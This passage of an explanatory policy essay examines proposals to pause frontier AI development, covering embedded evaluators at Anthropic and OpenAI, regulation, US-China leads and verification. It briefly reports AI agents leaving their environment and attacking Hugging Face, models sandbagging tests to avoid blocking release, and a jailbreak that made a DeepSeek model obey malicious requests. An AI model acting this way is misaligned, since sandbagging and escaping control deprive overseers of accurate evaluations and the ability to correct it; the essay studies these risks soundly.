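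Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October and OpenAI on 16 November. The table combines the companies' announcements with what the evaluators have said about the terms.

| Lab | Evaluator | Assignment and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, six people | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
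| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Testing models, still at an early stage | More limited than METR's rights |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers, using selected models and training records | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |
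| OpenAI | METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitors | Terms not announced in detail |
| OpenAI | Transluce, six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own alignment tests and a handful of models | Controls its report, but can publish nothing about internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Looking inside models during training to help OpenAI fix them | Will publish some findings as work progresses |

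thezvi welcomes OpenAI's programme and thinks it chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to. He also argues that it does not meet Altman's promise of access like an employee's. OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention that promise, which he reads as a sign that it may be retreating.

OpenAI's outside assessors have less access than its employees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like". In its own announcement, OpenAI offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the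 company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual evaluators and chooses which staff they meet. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the evaluators' statements confirm much of this. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

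The limits on talking to staff could be the most damaging. An evaluator who could talk freely to them might have connected the warnings that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack. A list of approved contacts could easily leave out the person with the awkward information, even if nobody intended to hide anything. Employees may also speak less openly if the company knows they are talking to an evaluator.

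Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models. This leaves a large gap, because the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was internal-only. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can halt a release. But the public will not see the results about these models, and one reason for inviting outsiders in was that the public did not want to rely on OpenAI's board.

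Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Transluce can also report every access request that OpenAI refused. These rights make a restricted review much more useful, because readers can see how much to discount a clean result. In the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood Research could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received.

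Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to auditing. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi says it looks like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders little reason to change their opinion of OpenAI.

### What METR could and could not publish about Anthropic

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. It gave METR company hardware and office space, and it can't veto METR's conclusions. Its other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators and has placed SecureBio in the lowest, where evaluators investigate a narrow topic and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can publicly dispute.

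The first big test of METR's rights was a study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. That speedup is central to the argument about a pause because it bears on how close the company is to recursive self-improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

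The redactions are reasonable on safety as well as commercial grounds, because a precise account of how Claude speeds up research could help every rival do the same. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement without seeing the facts behind it. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what they are missing.

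Capacity is also a problem. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who use methods built on decades of experience. Krell works in an industry that sells security testing, but the number of transcripts supports his point. Anthropic searched about 481 million of them for break-ins. Six people who each read one a minute, eight hours a day, would need more than 450 years to read them all. The evaluators will have to leave most of the reading to AI, as the Hugging Face investigators did, even though AI makes mistakes.

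### Are the evaluators independent?

METR has worked with both labs, and its critics say it is too close to them. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) reports that industry sceptics point to many financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. Many safety groups employ former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, use the companies' models for free and take money from donors who worry about human extinction.

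METR has had ties of this kind. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center. In 2022, the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended grants of about $1.5 million to the center. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the foundation's two chief executives, is the husband of Anthropic's president. A competitor of Anthropic's could reasonably object to being inspected by METR, though none of this shows that anyone has influenced METR's findings.

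The labs' power to choose their evaluators may matter more than old friendships. A lab can invite the groups it expects to be agreeable, and an evaluator whose work depends on access has a reason not to offend the company that grants it.

METR's record is the best reply to the concern that evaluators protect labs they are friendly with. In the section on automated research in its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk was very low. METR reviewed the section and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). METR also publicly disclosed Anthropic's heavy redactions in November. It probably would not have done either if it were protecting Anthropic.

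Defenders can add that few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them learned at the labs. Excluding everyone with a connection would leave evaluators who are independent but easier to fool. Some conflicts are avoidable, though. Transluce accepts only computing power, equipment and workspace as compensation for its OpenAI pilot. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists financial independence among its requirements and says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Accenture is an awkward choice by that standard, since it and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to large businesses.

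Critics also disagree about which way the evaluators are biased. Supporters of a pause worry that friendly evaluators will go easy on the labs. Some investors and politicians worry instead that evaluators who already fear AI will exaggerate its dangers and help the leading labs get rules that hold back their competitors. A harsh report from METR would reassure the first group and make the second more suspicious. Satisfying both would probably require someone other than the labs to choose the evaluators, and to include some who don't share METR's background.

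### Which checks are compulsory?

The White House accord that the leading American labs signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so it requires none of these arrangements. The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but each can decide what that means. The large difference between METR's access at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI shows how much those decisions can vary.

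California's SB 53 is binding, but it relies mostly on disclosure and doesn't require an independent audit. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The last requirement covers risks that rules about released products would miss. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and who may know things that outside evaluators never see.

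Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year, starting in 2028. They must also explain how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and test whether their precautions work. The auditor checks only compliance with the law, so a lab with a vague framework could probably pass. The first compulsory audits may also come after the period that most worries supporters of a pause, since OpenAI hopes that AI will be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028.

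The European Union can act sooner. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. The maximum fine for Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate of revenue, would be about $2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models. However, the EU's rules mainly concern models that companies put on the European market, so they may not cover a research prototype that stays inside an American lab.

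Courts can also order a lab to hand over documents and its staff to testify under oath, which no embedded evaluator can do. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro. OpenAI has not publicly described anything like 80 such incidents, so if he is right, its own account may be badly incomplete. But lawsuits can take years, and they usually begin after something has gone wrong.

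Amodei wants a federal law to make much of the present voluntary system compulsory. Three of the five principles in his November outline would require labs to assess their risks, submit to testing and auditing, and admit embedded evaluators. The other two would limit how fast labs can develop AI. Under such a law, careful labs would no longer have to compete with rivals that refuse outside checks, but they also could not cancel an evaluation they had come to regret.

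Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. At the end of 2026, no evaluator embedded at OpenAI or Anthropic could stop a training run. They could complain to executives or the board and, within limits, tell the public. That may be enough to shame a lab into fixing a faulty monitor, but it is much less likely to make one abandon a model worth billions of dollars unless a law or a regulator makes the evaluator's findings binding.

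### When nobody trusts the people proposing a pause

Distrust of the labs strengthens the case for a pause, but it also makes a pause harder to arrange. When four leading American labs endorsed a possible slowdown in September, critics quickly questioned their motives. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, said that Amodei was surely sincere but that his proposals would help Anthropic's business in the long term. Olson reports that Baker did not want "a few humans in control of intelligence".

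Other businesses have their own reasons to resist a slowdown. Many American companies save money by using open-weight models, and Chinese developers make most of the best ones. If China refused to join a slowdown, the American government might restrict those models, leaving their users more dependent on the labs that had asked for the slowdown. Businesses that suspect the labs of seeking this advantage can still support checks on them. Satya Nadella of Microsoft promotes open-weight models, yet Charnock and colleagues count him among the executives who have signalled general support for embedded evaluation.

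Several people with connections in Washington told Axios that they might start their own evaluation groups. These groups could win over politicians who would never believe METR, but they would have to find qualified people. Olson sees a reason to doubt self-regulation in Meta's Oversight Board, an earlier attempt by a technology company that he calls largely toothless. He considers the agreement among the four labs a huge step towards regulation, but expects distrust of the labs to prevent quick action. Politicians and competitors would have to accept a slowdown, and they are unlikely to be persuaded by one that the labs propose and their former colleagues verify.

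## Who would gain if the leading labs paused?

Even people with doubts about OpenAI and Anthropic may prefer them to whoever would take the lead if they stopped. That preference counts against a pause only if someone more dangerous would overtake them before the pause ended.

### How far ahead are the leaders?

People usually measure a lead by how many months a rival takes to match a model the leader already has. Estimates differ partly because they compare different things.

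| Gap | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Between the leading American labs | A few months | Informal judgement, and it changes with each release |
| Between the best American and Chinese models | About 7 months | Epoch AI's average, using public release dates |
| The same gap, counting unreleased models | About 9 months | Epoch's figure plus ChinaTalk's guess of two months |
| American lead if Chinese labs could not copy | About 13 months | IFP's calculation from computing power |
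| Between the best commercial and open-weight models | About 4 months | Estimates cited by Yeni Şafak |

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the figure from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, because OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. The four-month estimate for open-weight models is hard to reconcile with Epoch's seven-month estimate for Chinese models, since Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models. One of the figures is probably wrong, or the two rely on different tests.

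In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) put American models "at least several months" ahead and said that a lead of 12 to 24 months was possible if Washington tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese labs from copying American models. In July, Amodei wrote in a statement for Anthropic that copying could bring China to within a few months. Reports on the company's November delay put Chinese models six to twelve months behind. Anthropic wants the chip controls, and a small, threatened lead helps its case, but its figures are not far from Epoch's.

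The gap in computing power is much larger. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much as their Chinese competitors. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the US advantage over China at nine to one and argues that it will matter more as AI takes over research, because more chips will mean more AI researchers. If he is right, the United States could still make up a few months lost to a slowdown.

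The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is the hardest to estimate, because each keeps its unreleased models secret from the other. METR has worked inside both companies and may be able to estimate the gap better than either, but it probably couldn't share what it learned at one with the other.

### The surgical pause

Scott Alexander's 2023 review for Astral Codex Ten describes a plan called the surgical pause. A careful leading lab keeps going until just before AI becomes dangerous, then pauses, uses its lead to work on safety, and restarts shortly before its rival catches up. Alexander says that if the rival is two years behind, the pause should last "1.9999 years". One lab could do this without a treaty or a law, and in its current safety policy Anthropic promises something similar if it ever has a very capable model and a clear lead.

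Suppose the leading lab is four months ahead of a rival that never slows down, and both improve at the same speed. If AI becomes dangerous after three more months of progress by the leader, then without a pause the leader reaches that point in three months and the rival in seven.

If the leader pauses at the dangerous point for six weeks, it moves on after about four and a half months, more than two months before the rival gets there. If it pauses for six months, it moves on after nine months, and the rival will have passed that point two months earlier without stopping to do any safety work. The longer pause would still help if the leader published its findings and the rival used them.

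The leader has to choose the length of its pause without knowing the size of its lead. The table shows how much that matters.

| True lead | After a six-week pause | After a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | About 12 days behind | 5 months behind |
| 4 months | About 2.6 months ahead | 2 months behind |
| 9 months | About 7.6 months ahead | 3 months ahead |

Nobody knows how far away the dangerous point is, either. If it is two months away and the leader plans to stop after three, it will pass that point a month before the pause begins. If it is a year away, a leader that stops now uses up part of its lead studying models much weaker than the ones it is worried about.

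Alexander reports that supporters of the plan want to be very conservative about both unknowns. But being cautious about the lead means pausing briefly, while being cautious about the dangerous point means pausing early and perhaps several times. A lab with a four-month lead can't do much of both. It could pause for six weeks now and keep the other two and a half months for later. Anthropic's November delay would look roughly like this if its lead were four months.

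### Who is next in line?

In the example, a six-month pause gives the lead to the runner-up. If OpenAI or Anthropic paused, the runner-up would probably be the other. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks everyone else will find it hard to catch up with them. If Anthropic paused alone and OpenAI took the lead, the new leader would be only slightly less careful than the old one, judging by their grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. Someone who considers both companies responsible can't also argue that a pause by one of them would give the lead to an irresponsible company.

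Google DeepMind's grade was close to theirs, so the risk would change little if Google took the lead, unless small differences in these grades reflect large differences in danger.

The objection becomes stronger if all three companies pause and others do not. Meta came fourth in the index, and SpaceXAI, graded under its former name, xAI, failed. Musk has endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, but the endorsement does not commit him to pausing, and his company's record is worse than that of the labs it would overtake. A voluntary pause that left him free to continue could plausibly increase the risk.

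Anthropic (2026) collected much of the evidence about Chinese labs in its May paper. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any results of safety tests, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese labs also often release open-weight models, so users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the models.

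Anthropic and the American government both have reasons to make Chinese labs look bad, but a difference of 94% to 8% is too large for bias alone to explain. These figures measure how easily people can misuse a model, not whether a lab can control its own agents. The worst known failures of control in 2026 happened at American companies, though Chinese labs may have had similar accidents without disclosing them.

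Amodei's main fear about China is that an authoritarian government with the best AI could gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people far more thoroughly. On this view, a Chinese lab with excellent safety practices would still be a worse leader than an American lab with mediocre ones.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard argues that a slightly better model doesn't automatically produce military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, allies and logistics. He also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* also disputes Anthropic's assumption that armed forces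 could use new AI abilities almost immediately.

Their criticism applies better to weapons that have to be manufactured, such as tanks, than to hacking. If a Chinese lab had built a model like Claude Mythos first, the Chinese government could have used it against American computer systems without building any factories. But a brief advantage in hacking is far from permanent superiority, and how a Chinese lead compares with an American accident depends on which of those two outcomes someone thinks the lead would be more likely to produce.

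### Do followers slow down when the leader does?

A lab that trails can save time and money by copying. It can train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. It can also buy last year's training data cheaply, read about methods that have already worked, or steal secrets. According to ChinaTalk's summary of IFP's work, the American advantage in computing power should give American labs a lead of about 13 months, but distillation lets Chinese labs make up about half of that.

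If American labs released each new model to the public six months later, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap between them might hardly change. ChinaTalk also considers limits on computing power or on using AI to automate research, which it expects would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

A halt to training differs from either policy because the models already on sale remain available to copy. Chinese labs could keep closing the gap until they had learned all they could from those models, and would then have to advance the frontier themselves. As a rough guide, they would catch up in about seven months if copying stayed as useful as it has been, and in about 13 months if they had to rely on their own computing power. A six-month pause would probably leave the United States ahead in both cases, while a two-year pause would not.

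The evidence for these numbers is thin. IFP based its estimate of distillation partly on a few experiments by DeepSeek, and others have reached similar but quite variable results. The scale of the copying does suggest that Chinese labs find it valuable. ChinaTalk reports that one campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges with Claude.

American labs have begun to make copying harder. They now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that copiers obtain by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, Chinese progress should slow even without a pause, and American labs could pause for longer before Chinese labs caught up. But resellers still offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and people using a model to write software can see its actions even when they can't see its reasoning.

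China could also gain ground by using its chips more efficiently. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites reports that Chinese companies have found ways to reduce the computing their models need. ChinaTalk answers that labs with more chips should discover such methods faster because they can run more experiments, and that Chinese discoveries also spread to the United States.

None of this helps much with rivals inside the United States. OpenAI has its own chips, researchers and unreleased models, so it would probably continue at nearly full speed if Anthropic stopped.

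The lead over China also depends on decisions that no lab controls. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Chinese companies can rent advanced American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and Trump has been open to selling China some fairly powerful ones. Stricter controls might lead Beijing to restrict exports of the rare earths that American weapons need. A careful lab that planned a six-month pause around a nine-month lead could lose that lead because of a trade deal.

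### The prisoner's dilemma

People often compare competition between the labs to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the table, the first number is the outcome's value to lab A and the second is its value to lab B.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

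If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and only 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and nothing by pausing. A therefore continues whatever B does, and B reasons in the same way. They get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had paused.

But that result assumes that each lab would rather race ahead alone than have every lab pause. A lab that seriously fears an accident might value racing ahead alone at 2 instead of 4, since it could still cause a disaster. It would then want to pause if its rival did. With these numbers, it should pause whenever it thinks the other lab is more than 50% likely to do so. Two such labs mainly need reliable information about each other, whereas labs in a true prisoner's dilemma need someone to punish cheating. So if the labs are as responsible as their defenders believe, inspections might be enough to sustain a pause.

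The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* summarises a more detailed model of a two-player race, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The result depends on the gap between the players, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Both may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear betrayal. In a fourth outcome, the leader pauses and the follower speeds up to overtake it.

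The newspaper thinks Amodei is planning for that fourth outcome, because he wants American labs to slow down while export controls hold China back. In the model, a follower stops sprinting when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. Amodei devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing accident information with Beijing. The criticism is useful, though chip controls could still let the leader pause for longer before a determined follower caught up.

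### What the employees asked for

The employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They wanted help developing tools to slow automated AI research, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

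Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the ability to have one later. The petition is therefore good evidence that people inside the labs expect to need a way to pause, but not that they would support a pause now. Axios also reported Altman saying that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so the petition wasn't purely a staff revolt.

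Some signatories were blunter than the petition. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared a rapid takeoff in AI to a runaway nuclear reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." If he is right that survival requires coordination, labs acting responsibly on their own offer little protection.

### Cartel or safety agreement?

American competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on how fast they will improve their products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support. Critics of an exemption from this law suspect that the labs want it for other reasons. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

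Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) repeats Karpf's charge that Anthropic wants the law to burden its competitors, a strategy known as raising rivals' costs. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that preachers could support a ban on selling alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers could support it for profit. The article describes Amodei as both preacher and bootlegger. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that large companies can afford to comply with regulation, while new ones may not survive the cost.

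The worry that regulation favors the leading labs is reasonable for audits and paperwork, but it applies less to a pause. If a law banned only models more capable than today's best, a smaller company could keep improving until it reached the limit, and OpenAI and Anthropic would lose part of their advantage. A shared slowdown would still save them money, so a pause might benefit both them and their competitors.

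A law that binds everyone also avoids private deals between competitors, because the government sets the limit. Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to slow down, since it covers those that won't cooperate. People who suspect a cartel could support such a law and still oppose an exemption from competition law.

### What changes when everyone stops

A coordinated pause removes most of the worry about worse rivals. The lab in the earlier example loses its four-month lead if it stops alone for six months. If a law stops every American lab, the lab keeps that lead throughout the pause. Its nearest competitor outside the pause is a Chinese lab seven to nine months behind, and perhaps further behind if that lab has less to copy. If China joins too, the remaining competitors are secret projects and countries with far less computing power.

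An American law, which doesn't require Xi Jinping's agreement, would therefore provide much of the benefit of a pause. ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion about slower development, although it warns that every version has drawbacks. A pause longer than the American lead would require a treaty with China.

The remaining worry is cheating. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, because countries could not detect underground tests from a distance. The New Indian Express points out that AI training resembles an underground test. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering users' questions. An effective treaty would need inspectors inside the buildings, or chips that report what they are doing, and neither government has agreed to that.

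### Talking to Beijing

Amodei proposes four levels of agreement with China. The easiest is a ban on dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the last is a full pause. Kumari reports that Amodei considers a broad limit on the pace of AI much harder than the rest, because a country could gain enormously by breaking it. Amodei wants any agreement to have strong verification, or to be limited enough that a country could not gain a decisive military advantage by cheating.

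Xi visited Washington in late September. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments would hold talks on AI, and they planned a channel for discussing AI incidents. IFP recommends using the talks to write joint guidelines for managing rapid advances and prepare verification methods. The goal is modest, but a pause agreed in a crisis would fail if nobody had worked out how to verify it.

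The two sides are still far from agreement. Alberto reports that China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance. The accusation has some basis, since Amodei wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible. A country is unlikely to join a pause that its rival describes as a way of staying ahead.

American leaders have made agreement harder too. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". If both governments believe this, each has a strong reason to cheat and to expect the other to cheat.

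### Can governments run a pause?

Anyone who prefers a compulsory pause to trusting the labs has to trust officials to run it. The Trump administration doesn't want to run one. Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's September essay. His government also has a financial reason to avoid a pause. About 40% of the American stock market depends on optimism about AI, according to Axios, so a pause could cause a crash shortly before an election.

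Yet the same administration has already restricted access to AI models, though not their training. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan reports that the government did this with few rules and little transparency. These cases show that Washington can act against a lab within weeks when it wants to, and that its decisions can be arbitrary.

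Some opponents fear that governments would be unable to end a pause. Matthew Barnett, who raised this in the 2023 debate, estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. He thinks a temporary pause would naturally be extended, because nobody can prove that a new AI system is safe, and the longer the pause lasts, the bigger and more frightening the jump in capability when it ends. In 2011 Germany paused part of its nuclear power programme for three months, and the pause became part of a plan to close every plant.

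Barnett's examples also include pauses that ended. Scientists stopped some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 and soon resumed them under new rules. Since 2023, governments have done much more to speed up AI than to stop it, which makes a permanent ban look less likely than he feared. A law that expired unless legislators renewed it would further reduce the risk of a permanent ban, though frightened legislators could keep renewing it.

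Nora Belrose's objection is more serious, because it applies even to a pause that works. She thinks enforcing a global ban would probably require a global authority, which could become a permanent tyranny. In the discussion of her essay, she put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30% to 40% if governments enforced a worldwide pause, and the chance of catastrophe from failed alignment at 1% to 2%. On those estimates, a pause would be much more dangerous than not pausing, since it could remove at most two percentage points of risk and would add at least 30.

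David Manheim replied that countries have restricted nuclear weapons, human cloning and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer without creating a world government. He argued that most treaties do some good even when they fall short, and that none so far has led to global tyranny. Alexander thinks the worry about tyranny is silly, because when global treaties fail, it is normally because countries ignore them or refuse to sign. He also thinks voters who dislike AI would turn against a ban that interfered with their own laptops.

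The risk of tyranny depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. Training a frontier model currently takes huge data centres, which inspectors can find and visit without spying on ordinary people. Once small machines can train one, a government enforcing the pause would have to watch far more people. Belrose's estimate is therefore more plausible for a ban lasting decades than for a pause of a year or two.

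The economist Robin Hanson opposes pause regulation on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argues that the number of countries and companies that can afford powerful AI is growing fast, so a global ban would need to control more and more of them. He doubts that a breakthrough in controlling AI is close, so he sees little to gain by waiting for one. He also thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone soon, and that a successful civilisation of AIs would be valuable even without humans. Many people would reject that last view, which gives them more reason to accept the drawbacks of a pause.

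One reader replied that a pause could reduce the danger without any breakthrough. He expects nearly half the risk of an unregulated race to come from foolish mistakes that companies could avoid by using their existing methods more carefully. OpenAI's failure to connect its warnings before the Hugging Face attack is an example of such a mistake. Asked whether the same reasoning would justify regulating everything, he said he would apply it to any product whose designers say it might conquer us.

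Government officials can stop a training run without knowing how to build safe AI, just as a safety inspector can ground an aircraft without being able to design one. Alexander observes that regulators tend to fail by blocking too much. As evidence, he claims that the United States has had no major nuclear accident since it created its nuclear regulator in 1975, but this overlooks the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Regulators have also made new reactors so slow and expensive to build that companies have built very few. For someone worried mainly about extinction, blocking too much is a better failure than allowing too much, which is how labs under pressure tend to fail.

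The current American government might not fail in that way. An administration that considers the danger a hoax would probably appoint inspectors who agree with it, and could trade the pause away in its next negotiation with China. If an accident forced it to act anyway, it would have to improvise unless someone had already developed ways to inspect data centres. In July, the labs' employees asked the government to support that work.

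## Can the labs be trusted to slow down at the right time, and to use the time well?

The best argument against pausing now is that the leading labs, if they are responsible, will pause later, when their models become dangerous. That would be a better time to pause, because researchers could study the models they are afraid of and the labs would still have their lead to use. Bostrom's model, which favours a short pause near the end, also supports waiting.

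A comment under *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety will involve, describes an ambitious plan. Developers would build AI that is about as capable as the best human experts and trustworthy enough that they could rely on its judgement. They would then aim to have more than three years before they needed to build anything much smarter. No lab is three years ahead, so the plan works only if rivals wait too.

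A lab that means to stop later has to recognise the danger, agree that it is time to stop, accept what it will lose by stopping, and still control its models at that point. Even a usually careful lab could fail at one of these when it matters most.

### Would the labs recognise the danger?

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki predicts "further transformative capabilities" from models moderately better than today's. He writes that he doesn't know what these capabilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also expects models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them. Rodriguez adds that researchers have caught models deliberately doing badly on tests when a high score would have prevented their release. Models could therefore look safer on tests even as they become more dangerous.

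In the labs' defense, accidents can give a warning even if tests don't. The incidents of 2026 prompted OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some training, and small accidents will probably continue. But OpenAI failed to connect the warnings it had in the 46 days between its agents' first known trips onto the internet and the attack on Hugging Face.

A delay like that becomes more dangerous if AI progress speeds up. According to *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, software progress might become about ten times faster once AI can do all AI research, possibly just when AI gains extremely dangerous abilities. At that speed, 46 days would bring as much software progress as 15 months do now. The presentation lists things that could prevent this speedup, such as slow and expensive experiments, but finds none decisive. The tenfold figure is a guess, but a lab that plans to stop at the last moment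 is relying on that figure being too high.

### Would they agree that it was time to stop?

Lab staff will usually see ambiguous signs, such as an odd transcript or conflicting results from two monitors, rather than proof that a model is dangerous. Someone will then suggest waiting for clearer evidence.

Requiring everyone to agree before a lab stops is too strict a standard. If a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as a needless pause, the lab should stop once the chance of a catastrophe passes 1%, when most of its staff would still expect the model to be fine.

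Even when a threshold is precise, honest people can disagree about whether a lab is near it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That sounds close to one of the conditions for the remaining promise to delay in Anthropic's safety policy, which is that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. But METR's finding is about how much AI help speeds up the work, while the policy's condition is about how much the overall pace has risen. If the work is also getting harder, AI help could more than double the speed of the work while the overall pace stays flat.

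### Could they afford to stop, and would they still be in control?

If OpenAI pauses for a month today, its competitors gain about a month. Rodriguez points out that a competitor whose AI did all of its research might complete several months' work in that time. If the competitor worked ten times as fast as today, it would gain more than a year of progress at today's pace during a six-week pause. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day that its human researchers work. A lab that can pause for six weeks in 2026 without falling far behind might therefore be unable to do so later, when it needs the pause more.

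The leading lab might automate its research first and get far enough ahead to pause for a long time without losing its lead. But it would get that far ahead by moving fastest during the period when it most needed to be careful.

Some critics never believed that the labs would stop. When Anthropic called for a way to slow AI development in June 2026, the AI researcher Gary Marcus described the proposal as "cost-free" rhetoric about an option the company didn't plan to use, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, a critic named Giansiracusa said there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, because Elon Musk would never join one. Since then, OpenAI has paused training twice and Anthropic has delayed a major run. The critics were wrong about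 short delays, but neither lab has yet accepted a delay that clearly gave a competitor the lead.

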